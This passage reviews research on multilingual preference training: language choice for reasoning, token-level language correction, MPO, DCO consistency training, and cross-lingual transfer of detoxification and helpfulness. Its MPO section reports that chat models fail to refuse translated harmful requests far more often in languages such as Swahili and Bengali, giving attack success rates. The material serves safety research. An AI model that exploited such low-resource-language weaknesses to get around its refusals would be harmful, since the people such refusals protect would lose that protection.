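CRPO and CLO both fix in advance which language should be preferred. *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the outcome to choose the language of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The final answer is still supposed to be in the language of the prompt.

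Their starting point was that English is usually, but not always, the best language for a model to reason in. Qwen3-4B failed in English but succeeded when reasoning in another language on 3% to 9% of grade-school maths problems, depending on the language. The team first taught each model to reason in a language named in a short template. They then collected two reasoning traces per question, one in English and one in another language, and kept the trace that led to the better final answer. They marked maths answers right or wrong, used GPT-5-mini to score answers to questions about culture, and discarded ties.

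Most of the training is SFT on the winning traces. This raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 82.6% to 83.6% on the grade-school problems and from 78.2% to 81.6% on CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge. As models grew, the benefit of switching language shrank on the easier maths but persisted on the cultural questions.

The team then ran DPO with the winning trace as chosen and the losing one as rejected. Both traces follow the same prompt, so the standard DPO loss applies, and the chosen trace can be in either language. Across three model sizes and four tests, DPO raised six scores and lowered six, although Ye and colleagues say it improved the models further. The only large change was on translated competition maths, where the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 34.5% to 38.7%.

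A label based on results does not control the language of the answer. When told to reason in Swahili, the 4-billion-parameter x1 model did so 99.6% of the time but gave the final answer in Swahili only 24.0% of the time, compared with 26.4% for the original Qwen3-4B.

### Correcting one token

TLPO, the token-level method of Choo and colleagues, targets only the language of a response and tries to leave everything else unchanged. At the point where a response first leaves the target language, it tests each of the 16 most probable tokens by generating three more tokens after it and checking whether the text stays in the target language.

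The size of each update depends on the candidate's probability. Suppose that at some point in a Korean answer, an English token has a probability of 0.5 and two Korean tokens have 0.3 and 0.1. TLPO gives them training signals of −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. The Korean tokens share the gain in the same 3 to 1 ratio as their original probabilities, which should preserve the model's ranking of which Korean word fits better. In a test with Llama 3.1, accuracy on other tasks fell by 4.4 points when TLPO used four candidates and by less than one point when it used sixteen.

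For the DPO and ORPO baselines, the team sampled 16 responses per prompt and paired a response that had no wrong-language words with one that did. They tested four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The pass rate is the share of responses with no wrong-language words, and accuracy is the average score on ten tests of general ability. Because English terms are normal in many languages, the team ignored English words in one set of experiments and counted them as errors in another.

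| Method | Pass rate, English ignored | Accuracy | Pass rate, English an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| SFT | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

When English was ignored, the models had little confusion left to remove, and TLPO's pass rate was practically the same as SFT's. But SFT lost almost eight points of accuracy, while DPO and ORPO lost two or three and TLPO lost 0.3. Under the stricter rule, every method lost accuracy. The team attributes this to suppressing a language that the models rely on for knowledge and reasoning.

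TLPO outperforms DPO on average, but not for every model. With Llama 3.1 8B and English ignored, both methods had an accuracy of 55.95% and their pass rates differed by 0.3 points. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that TLPO suits errors with a definite location. Unhelpfulness is usually spread over a whole answer, so TLPO has no obvious way to teach a model to give better answers.

In the TLPO experiments, DPO did better than ORPO on language, whereas Lee, Woo and colleagues found the opposite in Korean. The training pairs may explain the difference. ORPO mostly trains a model to imitate the chosen response. In the Korean experiment, that response came from a Korean dataset and could teach the models something new. In the TLPO experiments, it was the model's own output, so imitation had less to add. Lee, Woo and colleagues also found no significant loss of ability after ORPO, but they checked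 only a Korean multiple-choice test.

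## What if the comparison runs across two prompts in different languages?

CLO and CRPO compare responses in two languages after a single prompt. One could instead use a model's behaviour on an English prompt to correct its behaviour on the Swahili translation. The obstacle, as noted earlier, is that the partition function then no longer cancels. For an English answer to the English prompt and a Swahili answer to the Swahili prompt, the difference in reward is

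r(x_en, y_en) − r(x_sw, y_sw) = β log( π*(y_en|x_en) / π_ref(y_en|x_en) ) − β log( π*(y_sw|x_sw) / π_ref(y_sw|x_sw) ) + β log Z(x_en) − β log Z(x_sw)

The last two terms can differ even if the rewards are the same in both languages, because Z also depends on the reference policy. Suppose β is 1 and a question has two possible answers in each language, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0. Suppose also that the reference policy usually answers well in English and badly in Swahili.

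| | Good answer, reference | Good answer, optimum | Log-ratio of good | Log-ratio of bad | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.8 | 0.916 | 0.135 | −0.865 | 0.865 |
| Swahili | 0.1 | 0.232 | 0.841 | −0.159 | 0.159 |

The two good answers have equal rewards, so each should win half the time. The log-ratios alone give the Swahili answer a 67% chance of winning, only because the model had more room to improve in Swahili.

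Within each row, however, the good answer's log-ratio minus the bad one's is exactly 1, the true difference in reward. Differences between the log-ratios of two answers to the same prompt can be compared across prompts, even though single log-ratios cannot. Multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO) and direct consistency optimisation (DCO) both use such differences.

### Copying the English safety gap

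Chat models tend to refuse harmful requests more reliably in English than in Swahili. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the model's English behaviour as the standard for its other languages. For each harmful request they take a safe response y_w, which is a refusal, and an unsafe response y_l, and calculate a reward gap:

G = (1/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (1/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x)

This is SimPO's length-normalised reward for the safe response minus that for the unsafe one. It contains no reference policy and no Z.

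The team translated 100 requests from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English dataset of safety preferences, and measured the gap and the attack success rate (the share of requests the model failed to refuse) in six languages. Each cell gives the gap, then the attack success rate.

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.58 / 9% | 0.36 / 22% | 0.29 / 50% | 0.60 / 15% | 0.04 / 55% | 0.05 / 57% |
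| Gemma 2 9B | 2.32 / 0% | 0.69 / 9% | 0.44 / 14% | 0.76 / 4% | 0.42 / 24% | 0.41 / 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.87 / 13% | 1.81 / 9% | 0.69 / 21% | 0.78 / 20% | 0.14 / 69% | 0.20 / 98% |

A gap of 1.58 means that the geometric mean of Llama's token probabilities is about 4.9 times as high for an English refusal as for an unsafe English answer. In Swahili, it is only 1.05 times as high.

Within each model, a larger gap mostly goes with fewer successful attacks. But the attack success rate also includes irrelevant answers, and in Bengali and Swahili, Qwen2.5 often wrote text unrelated to the request. Its 98% rate in Swahili therefore partly reflects how badly it handles the language.

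MPO trains the gap in the target language, G_t, towards the English gap, G_en, with a squared loss:

L₁ = average of ( β G_t − G_en )²

The policy in training supplies G_t, and the frozen reference model supplies G_en. For a Swahili pair with a gap of 0.05 and an English gap of 1.58, the loss at β = 1 is 2.34. The loss falls to zero when the Swahili gap reaches 1.58 and rises again if the gap grows further. According to an appendix to the paper, the model preserves or enlarges a gap above the target, but gradient descent on this loss would shrink it.

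β has another meaning here. The loss is zero when G_t equals G_en/β, so a larger β lowers the target. Zhao and colleagues set β to 1.0 for Llama and 1.5 for the other two models. Gemma's average English gap is 2.32, so its average target is about 1.55.

Freezing the English gap matters because training could otherwise lower the loss by shrinking that gap to match the Swahili one. A version that computed both gaps from the current policy did worse on safety and general ability with all three models.

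A second term keeps the model's English behaviour stable. It penalises changes in h, the hidden vector at the last token of the English prompt:

L₂ = average of ‖h − h_ref‖²

The full loss is L₁ + L₂.

### Why MPO leaves out the log-ratio

By the reasoning in the example at the start of this section, MPO could also compare differences of log-ratios, since Z cancels within each language. But the usual reference policy is the model before training, so every log-ratio starts at zero. The English gap would therefore be zero too, and MPO would have nothing to copy.

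Zhao and colleagues also tested the pretrained base models as references instead. For Llama, the gaps were 27.0 in English, 29.8 in Swahili and 32.2 in Bengali, so the gap was larger in the two languages where the model was much less safe. They attribute this partly to the choice of reference and the lack of length normalisation.

Length is a serious problem because refusals are short and harmful answers are often long. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens and an unsafe answer has 300, with the following average log-probabilities per token.

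| | Refusal | Unsafe answer | Difference per token | Difference in totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.50 | −2.08 | 1.58 | 609 |
| Swahili | −3.00 | −3.05 | 0.05 | 825 |

Swahili has almost no safety gap per token, but its gap in total log-probability is larger than the English one because 270 extra tokens of improbable Swahili add up. A squared loss on the totals would therefore reduce the Swahili gap and make the unsafe answer relatively more likely. Something like this may have happened when the team removed length normalisation from MPO, since the average attack success rate on their main test rose to 45.1%, from 31.9% before any training.

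With this choice, MPO no longer follows from the RLHF objective. Its loss resembles the IPO loss, which also pulls a difference towards a target, but IPO derives its target from the KL penalty, while MPO takes its target from a regularity measured in three models. Like the DPO and IPO losses, L₁ does nothing to prevent likelihood displacement, and L₂ covers only English.

### How much safer MPO made the models

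Zhao and colleagues used only 700 training pairs, 100 in each of seven languages. They took 100 English requests, paired each model's own refusal with an unsafe answer from the dataset, and used Google Translate to put the pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. They used the same 700 pairs for the baselines.

Their main test was MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated by hand. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The average covers English, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili.

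| Method | Average | English | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 14.6% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| SFT | 22.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% | 39.4% |
| SimPO | 23.0% | 9.2% | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| DPO | 14.7% | 6.4% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 11.5% | 9.5% | 18.7% | 21.3% |
| MPO | 6.0% | 2.2% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

DPO halved the average but hardly changed the figure for Swahili, where MPO made the largest difference. On AdvBench-X, another translated set of harmful requests, the average was 20.9% before training, 5.4% with DPO and 2.3% with MPO.

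The other models improved less. Gemma's average on MultiJail fell from 11.0% to 10.6% with DPO and to 6.8% with MPO. Qwen's fell from 37.6% to 36.0% with DPO and to 30.3% with MPO, and after MPO it still failed to refuse 92.4% of the Swahili requests. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's weak Swahili. A model that cannot follow a request in a language has little chance of recognising it as harmful, whatever its English gap.

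GPT-4o translated each response into English and classified it as safe, unsafe or irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar pipeline agreed closely with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because the classification is based on the translation, an English refusal of a Swahili request can count as a success. The training pairs do not address this mismatch either, since both responses are always in the prompt's language.

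General ability changed little. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4o scores conversations from 1 to 10, Llama's average over seven languages rose from 5.17 to 5.25. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, its accuracy fell from 67.7% to 67.1% in English and from an average of 45.4% to 44.7% in the other languages. Its Swahili score on grade-school maths rose from 40.8% to 53.6%, but SFT and ORPO raised it slightly more, so the gain probably came from the training data. None of these tests is designed to detect whether a model has started refusing harmless requests, the most obvious risk of training on 700 refusals.

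The term that holds English hidden vectors in place helped. Without it, the average attack success rate was a little lower, at 4.9%, but the MT-Bench score dropped to 4.86. Replacing it with a KL penalty kept the MT-Bench score at 5.32, but the safety training failed, with an attack success rate of 42.1%.

### Does the English gap have to come from each example?

Zhao and colleagues argue that MPO works because each Swahili pair gets a target from its own English counterpart. They tested this by replacing the English gap with the same constant for every pair, but their results count against that explanation.

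| Target for Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success, average | MT-Bench, average |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 5.17 |
| 0.1 | 56.9% | 4.82 |
| 0.5 | 21.2% | 5.09 |
| 1.0 | 7.2% | 4.99 |
| 1.58 | 5.1% | 5.17 |
| 2.0 | 2.1% | 4.47 |
| Each pair's English gap (MPO) | 6.0% | 5.25 |

The constant 1.58 is the average English gap in the training set. The paper says that using this constant brings only limited gains, but the results were slightly better than MPO's on safety and slightly worse on MT-Bench. The individual English gaps seem to add little beyond their average.

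The size of the target also explains most of the results of another experiment, in which the team replaced the English gap with another language's. With Arabic gaps, which average 0.60, the attack success rate was 17.0%, between the results for constants of 0.5 and 1.0. With Bengali gaps, which average 0.04, it was 58.2%, close to the result for a constant of 0.1. The larger size of the English gaps is a simpler explanation than Zhao and colleagues' interpretation, which is that English provides a better signal.

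Qwen is an exception. Its English and Chinese gaps are nearly equal on average, yet the attack success rate was 30.3% with Chinese targets and 35.6% with English ones. Unless that difference is due to chance, something besides the average gap must affect the success rate.

Even if only the average matters, measuring it in English is useful. A team adapting a model to Swahili has no obvious way to choose between 1.0 and 2.0 in advance, and the table shows that 2.0 noticeably harms general ability.

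### Making two languages agree on the answer

The slides for *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) give the example of a model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked in English and Sydney when asked in Swahili. Unlike MPO, which needs to know which response is safe, the paper's method, DCO, uses no labels. It trains the model to give matching answers without telling it which answer is correct.

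The paper behind the slides, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Language Models for Crosslingual Knowledge Consistency*, sets this up as a reinforcement learning problem. The reward for an English answer is the log-probability that the reference policy gives to its Swahili translation after the Swahili prompt. For English prompts, the objective is

maximise the average of β₁ log π_ref(y_sw|x_sw), minus KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

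where y_sw is the translation of the English answer y_en. Swahili prompts have the mirror image of this objective, with a strength β₂.

Here β₁ multiplies the reward, whereas β in DPO multiplies the KL penalty. Dividing the objective by β₁ gives the usual RLHF form with a KL weight of 1/β₁. A larger β₁ therefore moves the policy further from the reference, the opposite effect of a larger β in DPO.

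The optimum follows from the general formula for π*. The exponential of β₁ log π_ref(y_sw|x_sw) is just π_ref(y_sw|x_sw) raised to the power β₁, so

π*(y_en|x_en) = π_ref(y_en|x_en) × π_ref(y_sw|x_sw)^β₁ / Z(x_en)

π*(y_sw|x_sw) = π_ref(y_sw|x_sw) × π_ref(y_en|x_en)^β₂ / Z(x_sw)

Each optimum is a weighted geometric mean of the reference policy's distributions in the two languages, except that the exponents, 1 and β₁, add up to more than one. This makes the result more sharply peaked than a true geometric mean.

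Suppose the only candidates are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, and the model somewhat favours Canberra in English but strongly favours Sydney in Swahili. The table gives the optimal probabilities of the three cities, in that order, for different strengths.

| Strengths | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 |
| β₁ = 1, β₂ = 1 | 0.26, 0.72, 0.03 | 0.26, 0.72, 0.03 |
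| β₁ = 0.1, β₂ = 10 | 0.48, 0.43, 0.09 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 |
| β₁ = 10, β₂ = 0.1 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.21, 0.71, 0.09 |
| β₁ = 0.1, β₂ = 0.1 | 0.48, 0.43, 0.09 | 0.21, 0.71, 0.09 |

With β₁ and β₂ both set to 1, the model's preferences become identical in the two languages. Both favour the wrong answer, Sydney, because the model's original preference for Sydney in Swahili was stronger than its preference for Canberra in English. A small β₁ with a large β₂ leaves the English preference nearly unchanged and brings the Swahili preference into line with it, which gives Canberra in both languages.

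In the last row the languages still disagree, because the product of the strengths is not 1. To see why the product matters, raise the Swahili optimum to the power β₁. Apart from a constant, this gives

π_ref(y_sw|x_sw)^β₁ × π_ref(y_en|x_en)^(β₁β₂)

If β₁β₂ = 1, this is the English optimum. The English probabilities are then the Swahili ones raised to a positive power and rescaled, which preserves their order. So when β₁β₂ = 1, the optimal policy ranks the answers identically in the two languages, though the probabilities match only if both strengths are 1.

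### A loss without the partition function

Optimising this objective by reinforcement learning would mean generating answers and translating them throughout training. DCO avoids this by rearranging the optimum, much as DPO does. Taking logarithms gives the optimal log-ratio of an English answer:

log( π*(y_en|x_en) / π_ref(y_en|x_en) ) = β₁ log π_ref(y_sw|x_sw) − log Z(x_en)

Take two candidate answers, a and b, which exist in both languages. Let d_en be the log-ratio of a minus the log-ratio of b after the English prompt, and d_sw the same difference after the Swahili prompt. Subtracting one log-ratio from the other removes Z, so at the optimum d_en equals β₁ times the reference policy's difference in log-probability between a and b in Swahili. DCO trains towards this equality in both directions:

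L_DCO = average of | d_en − β₁ log( π_ref(a_sw|x_sw) / π_ref(b_sw|x_sw) ) | + | d_sw − β₂ log( π_ref(a_en|x_en) / π_ref(b_en|x_en) ) |

With Canberra as a, Sydney as b and both strengths at 1, the English target is log(0.2/0.7) = −1.25 and the Swahili target is log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. Both differences start at zero, so the initial loss is 1.48.

Neither candidate is marked as chosen. The loss specifies by how much their relative probability should change, so training has a definite end point, unlike DPO on a pair with a single recorded preference. Any term that depends only on the prompt does not affect the loss, because it cancels in d_en and d_sw just as Z does.

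As with DPO, both candidates could therefore lose probability to other text. The main tests would not detect this because they only compare the listed candidates' probabilities with each other.

### Consistency and accuracy after DCO

Liu, Qi and colleagues measured consistency with RankC, which compares how a model ranks the same candidates in two languages and gives most weight to the top of the ranking. With four options, agreement on the top choice accounts for 64% of the weight. A score of 100 means identical rankings, but two unrelated rankings average about 38.

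They compared DCO with SFT, DPO and CALM (2025) on MMMLU, the multilingual test of general knowledge, training each model on 12 languages together. Only SFT and DPO used the correct answers. CALM takes a majority vote among the model's answers in different languages, then uses DPO to train the model towards the winning answer in every language. The table shows the change in consistency, then in accuracy outside English, in percentage points.

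| Model | SFT | DPO | CALM | DCO | DPO, then DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.6 / +6.7 | +12.3 / +13.9 | +4.2 / +4.1 | +10.6 / +9.6 | +13.1 / +13.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.6 / +1.6 | +6.5 / +3.4 | +3.0 / 0.0 | +6.5 / +2.5 | +10.2 / +2.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.2 / +0.5 | +3.0 / +4.2 | +0.3 / −1.1 | +2.7 / +1.3 | +4.4 / +4.3 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | +3.5 / +0.5 | +1.3 / +2.5 | +1.4 / −2.1 | +5.3 / +0.5 | +3.1 / +2.6 |
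| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.3 / +5.9 | +10.1 / +8.8 | +3.0 / −5.0 | +9.4 / +7.6 | +13.8 / +8.9 |

DCO came close to DPO in consistency without using any correct answers, and it beat CALM on both measures with every model. DPO improved accuracy more with all five models, so labels are still useful. Running DCO after DPO gave the highest consistency with four of the models. With Aya, DCO alone was more consistent, although the paper claims that the combination was best for every model.

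SFT's small effect may be partly due to its low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one twentieth of DCO's.

The team also trained models on English and one other language at a time. The gains were largest on BMLAMA, where the model completes factual statements such as "Berlin is the capital of". With Llama 3.1 8B, average consistency with English rose from 40.9 to 56.6. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 68.4% in English and from 35.8% to 53.4% in the other languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues suggest that BMLAMA benefits more because its answers are names, whereas those in the other tests are option letters. A letter has no meaning of its own, so the model may learn less from being trained to prefer "C" in two languages than from being trained to prefer "Germany" and its translation.

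Some of the effect carries over to other subjects. After training on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, Qwen2.5 14B was about 11 points more consistent in anatomy, genetics and mathematics. In world history the gains were smaller, and consistency between English and Swahili fell slightly.

### Choosing a strength for each language

The joint experiments left out Swahili and Yoruba because most of the models did no better than guessing in those languages. The team tested each one separately, paired with English, and varied the strengths while keeping their product at 1. In the table, β₁ is the strength for English.

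| Pair and strengths | English accuracy | Other language's accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, β₁ = 1, β₂ = 1 | −4.8 | +2.3 | 49.4 → 59.2 |
| Swahili, β₁ = 10, β₂ = 0.1 | −11.7 | +0.2 | 49.4 → 59.5 |
| Swahili, β₁ = 0.1, β₂ = 10 | slight gain | +4.2 | 49.4 → 56.6 |
| Yoruba, β₁ = 1, β₂ = 1 | −15.9 | −1.2 | 45.7 → 57.2 |
| Yoruba, β₁ = 10, β₂ = 0.1 | −20.0 | −1.2 | 45.7 → 55.4 |
| Yoruba, β₁ = 0.1, β₂ = 10 | +3.0 | +1.4 | 45.7 → 51.7 |

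As in the Canberra example, equal strengths let errors in the weaker language spread to English. With Yoruba, equal strengths lowered English accuracy by almost 16 points, yet they raised consistency more than the setting that improved both languages did. Consistency alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing the strengths, because a model that repeats its Yoruba mistakes in English also scores well on it.

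Holding English steady worked best for both pairs, but the gains were modest relative to the number of answers that changed. In the best Swahili setting, the model changed 54% of its Swahili answers and 19% of its English ones, and gained about four points in Swahili. In Yoruba, it changed 60% of its answers and gained 1.4 points. Most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out.

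Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend anchoring whichever language the model knows best, which need not be English, and using equal strengths when two languages are about equally good. They also suggest checking how many answers change in each language. If too many change in the language that should stay stable, its strength is too high.

### What DCO assumes about translation

The rankings are guaranteed to be identical only if each English answer matches exactly one Swahili answer, and vice versa. This is a reasonable assumption for a list of cities and trivially true for the letters A to D. It fails for a paragraph of advice, which has many good translations, each with its own small probability.

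Even a one-word completion can have very different probabilities in two languages. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after "The capital of France is", but only 13% after the German version of the prompt. Liu, Qi and colleagues use this example to argue against defining consistency as exactly equal probabilities, since wording and tokenisation differ between languages. However, the optimum requires exactly equal probabilities when both strengths are 1.

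A pilot experiment used the same reward in online DPO for English and Chinese, with solutions that Qwen2.5 7B wrote out itself instead of fixed candidates. The model's accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 89.2% to 90.0% in English and from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese. This suggests that the reward can help with longer responses, though each problem still had a single correct numerical answer.

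Some questions should have different answers in different languages. For example, someone asking for the emergency number in Swahili may need a different number from someone asking in English. Liu, Qi and colleagues warn that enforcing consistency too strongly could erase legitimate cultural differences, and the loss cannot distinguish these differences from mistakes. Training pairs for DCO therefore have to come from questions whose answers do not depend on who is asking.

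## Do preferences learned in English carry over to other languages without bilingual pairs?

MPO and DCO take their training signal from English, but they still train on text in the target language. A simpler option is to run ordinary DPO on English pairs alone and hope the model applies the same preferences when it writes in Korean or Swahili. Researchers call this zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. It works well for some preferences and hardly at all for others.

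### Toxic text in 17 languages

The clearest success is in detoxification, which aims to stop a model from continuing a hostile prompt with more abuse. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a chosen harmless continuation and a rejected toxic one. They tested the models on about 1,000 provocative prompts in 17 languages, sampling 25 short continuations of each. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, along with perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text.

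| Model | Toxic at least once, before → after | Perplexity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 |
| Aya 23 8B | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 |

The share of toxic continuations is much lower than these percentages. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, mGPT's figures would mean that about 2.5% of continuations were toxic before training and 0.16% after.

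The larger models improved less, probably because training updated under 2% of their parameters, compared with all of the parameters in mGPT and the smaller BLOOM. All six models became less fluent, and the larger ones mostly wrote less varied text.

### Why detoxification transfers

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in mGPT's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Each neuron in such a layer has a key vector k and a value vector v. Given a hidden vector h, the layer adds up the contributions of its neurons:

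output = sum over neurons j of f(k_j·h) × v_j

Here f is a non-linear function. The key vector determines when the neuron is active, and the value vector determines which tokens the neuron then makes more likely.

The team trained a classifier on English comments to find the direction in the hidden space that indicates toxicity. Of the 100 value vectors closest to that direction, 36 belonged to neurons that were active after toxic English prompts. Several of these vectors promote related words in many languages at once. One raises the scores of words for women and girls in English, Spanish, German, Russian and Swedish.

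The same neurons also respond to toxic prompts in other languages. Lowering their activations by hand reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, although they are a small fraction of mGPT's 196,608 neurons of this kind. DPO on English pairs also lowered their activations in every language. These neurons can therefore cause toxicity in all 17 languages, but they may not account for most of DPO's effect, since training changed the rest of the network too.

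If shared representations explain the transfer, it should be stronger for languages that the model represents similarly to English. To test this, the team took 200 toxic prompts in each language and checked how often the English sentence with the most similar hidden vector was the correct translation. This accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Toxicity fell most in the Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in mGPT's training data.

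The automatic toxicity scorer covers only high- and medium-resource languages, so the study could not include Yoruba. The correlation suggests that transfer to Yoruba would be weaker.

Earlier studies that Li and colleagues cite found that refusals of harmful requests transfer poorly across languages. One possible reason detoxification transfers better is that it only requires a model to suppress toxic text. To refuse a request in Swahili, a model must understand that the request is harmful and write a suitable reply.

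### Helpfulness in 23 languages

General helpfulness transfers much less than detoxification. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23 8B, a model with SFT in 23 languages but no preference training. They compared DPO with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an online reinforcement learning method simpler than PPO. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models with the original and could declare a tie, so the table gives the win percentage minus the loss percentage.

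| Training prompts | DPO, English | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, English | RLOO, all 23 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | +18.5 | +2.7 | +9.0 | +7.5 |
| 50,000 in 5 languages | +22.0 | +4.7 | +25.0 | +18.6 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | +8.0 | +9.9 | +16.0 | +16.0 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | +26.5 | +11.2 | +18.0 | +16.4 |

English-only DPO gained 18.5 points in English but an average of 2.0 in the other 22 languages. With 200 test prompts per language, that average has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, so the gain is hard to distinguish from no transfer. English-only RLOO gained 7.3 points in the same languages. When the training data covered five languages, DPO gained 3.8 points in the 18 unseen languages and RLOO gained 19.4.

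How Dang and colleagues built their pairs probably contributed to the weak transfer from English. For each prompt in another language, a strong multilingual model wrote one response in that language, and the other was a machine translation of a different model's English response. The reward model ranked the translated response lower 91% of the time, so training on these pairs teaches a model to avoid text that reads like a translation. Training on the English pairs cannot teach this because both responses were originally in English.

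Transfer between languages other than English also occurs in machine translation. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, used DQO, a variant of DPO in which a model that estimates translation quality replaces human judges. Training on some of a translation model's languages improved translation for all of them, according to automatic metrics and human evaluation. Translation is a narrower task than conversation, and the qualities of a good translation are probably similar across languages.

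### The choice of language does not transfer

English pairs contain no information about which language to answer in. In *LaCoMSA*, Tran, O’Sullivan and Nguyen (2026) tested a version of Llama 3 8B trained on English data with SFT and then DPO. It answered in the right language for 99.8% of English prompts, but for only 84% of French prompts, 75% of Spanish, 73% of German and 71% of Russian.

The problem also affects released models. Dang and colleagues report that Meta used both DPO and PPO for Llama 3 8B Instruct. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares this model and its 70B version with the English-trained 8B model on X-AlpacaEval, a translated version of AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

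| Model | English | Spanish | French | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SFT and DPO in English | 17.2% | 11.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.5% | 17.5% | 13.6% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 36.5% | 30.7% | 23.3% | 8.3% | 7.4% |

The 70B model is more than twice as good as the first model in English but worse in German and Russian. Language confusion is the likely reason, since Marchisio and colleagues found that the 70B model often answered in the wrong language. Meta has not published its preference data, so these results do not isolate the effect of English-only training.

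### Using an English DPO model to grade other languages

A model trained with DPO on English pairs has an implicit reward, and one can calculate that reward for text in any language. Yang and colleagues use it to create preference pairs in languages that have none. Their method, implicit cross-lingual rewarding, repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy writes ten answers to each prompt in the target language, say Spanish.
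2. The program pairs each answer with the English version of the prompt, preceded by an instruction to answer only in Spanish. Call this combined prompt x′.
3. Each answer y receives a score:

   score(y) = β log( π_θ(y|x′) / π_SFT(y|x′) ) − α|y|

4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, both attached to the original Spanish prompt.
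5. The policy trains on these pairs with DPO and an NLL term averaged over tokens.

Here π_SFT is the model before any DPO. The team chooses the per-token penalty α separately for each language so that chosen and rejected answers have similar average lengths.

Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 0.002 per token. One answer has 200 tokens and a log-ratio of 20, so its score is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6. Another has 500 tokens and a log-ratio of 25, so its score is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The shorter answer scores higher, although the longer one has the higher implicit reward.

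All ten answers share the prompt x′, so β log Z(x′) does not affect their ranking. The method assumes that an answer's rank under the English prompt carries over to the Spanish prompt, which is plausible because the two prompts have the same meaning. It also assumes that an implicit reward learned from English answers is accurate for Spanish ones.

To test the scores, the team had GPT-4o judge 100 pairs per language. The table gives the share of pairs on which GPT-4o's judgement matched the scores.

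| How each answer was scored | All five languages | Without English |
|---|---|---|
| Under the English prompt, with the language instruction | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Under the original prompt | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| After translation into English | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| By a reward model trained on multilingual human votes | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The first three methods are identical for English prompts, where all score 0.71, so the last column is the fairer comparison. The English prompt clearly helps. Translating the answers makes the scores no better than guessing, which Yang and colleagues attribute to distortion by the translation. The three-point gap between the best method and the separate reward model is too small to matter with 400 pairs.

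Even at 65% accuracy, about one label in three is wrong, but training on these labels helped. The training used 3,000 UltraFeedback prompts in each of five languages. The average length-controlled win rate on X-AlpacaEval rose from 12.3% to 16.5% after the first round and 18.2% after the second. The uncorrected rate rose from 13.7% to 26.4% over the two rounds, but answers also became a third longer. The length-controlled rate for English also rose, from 17.2% to 21.2%.

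In a separate run with lower-resource languages, the uncorrected win rate rose from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. If all ten Swahili answers are poor, the chosen answer will be poor.

### Labels from other sources

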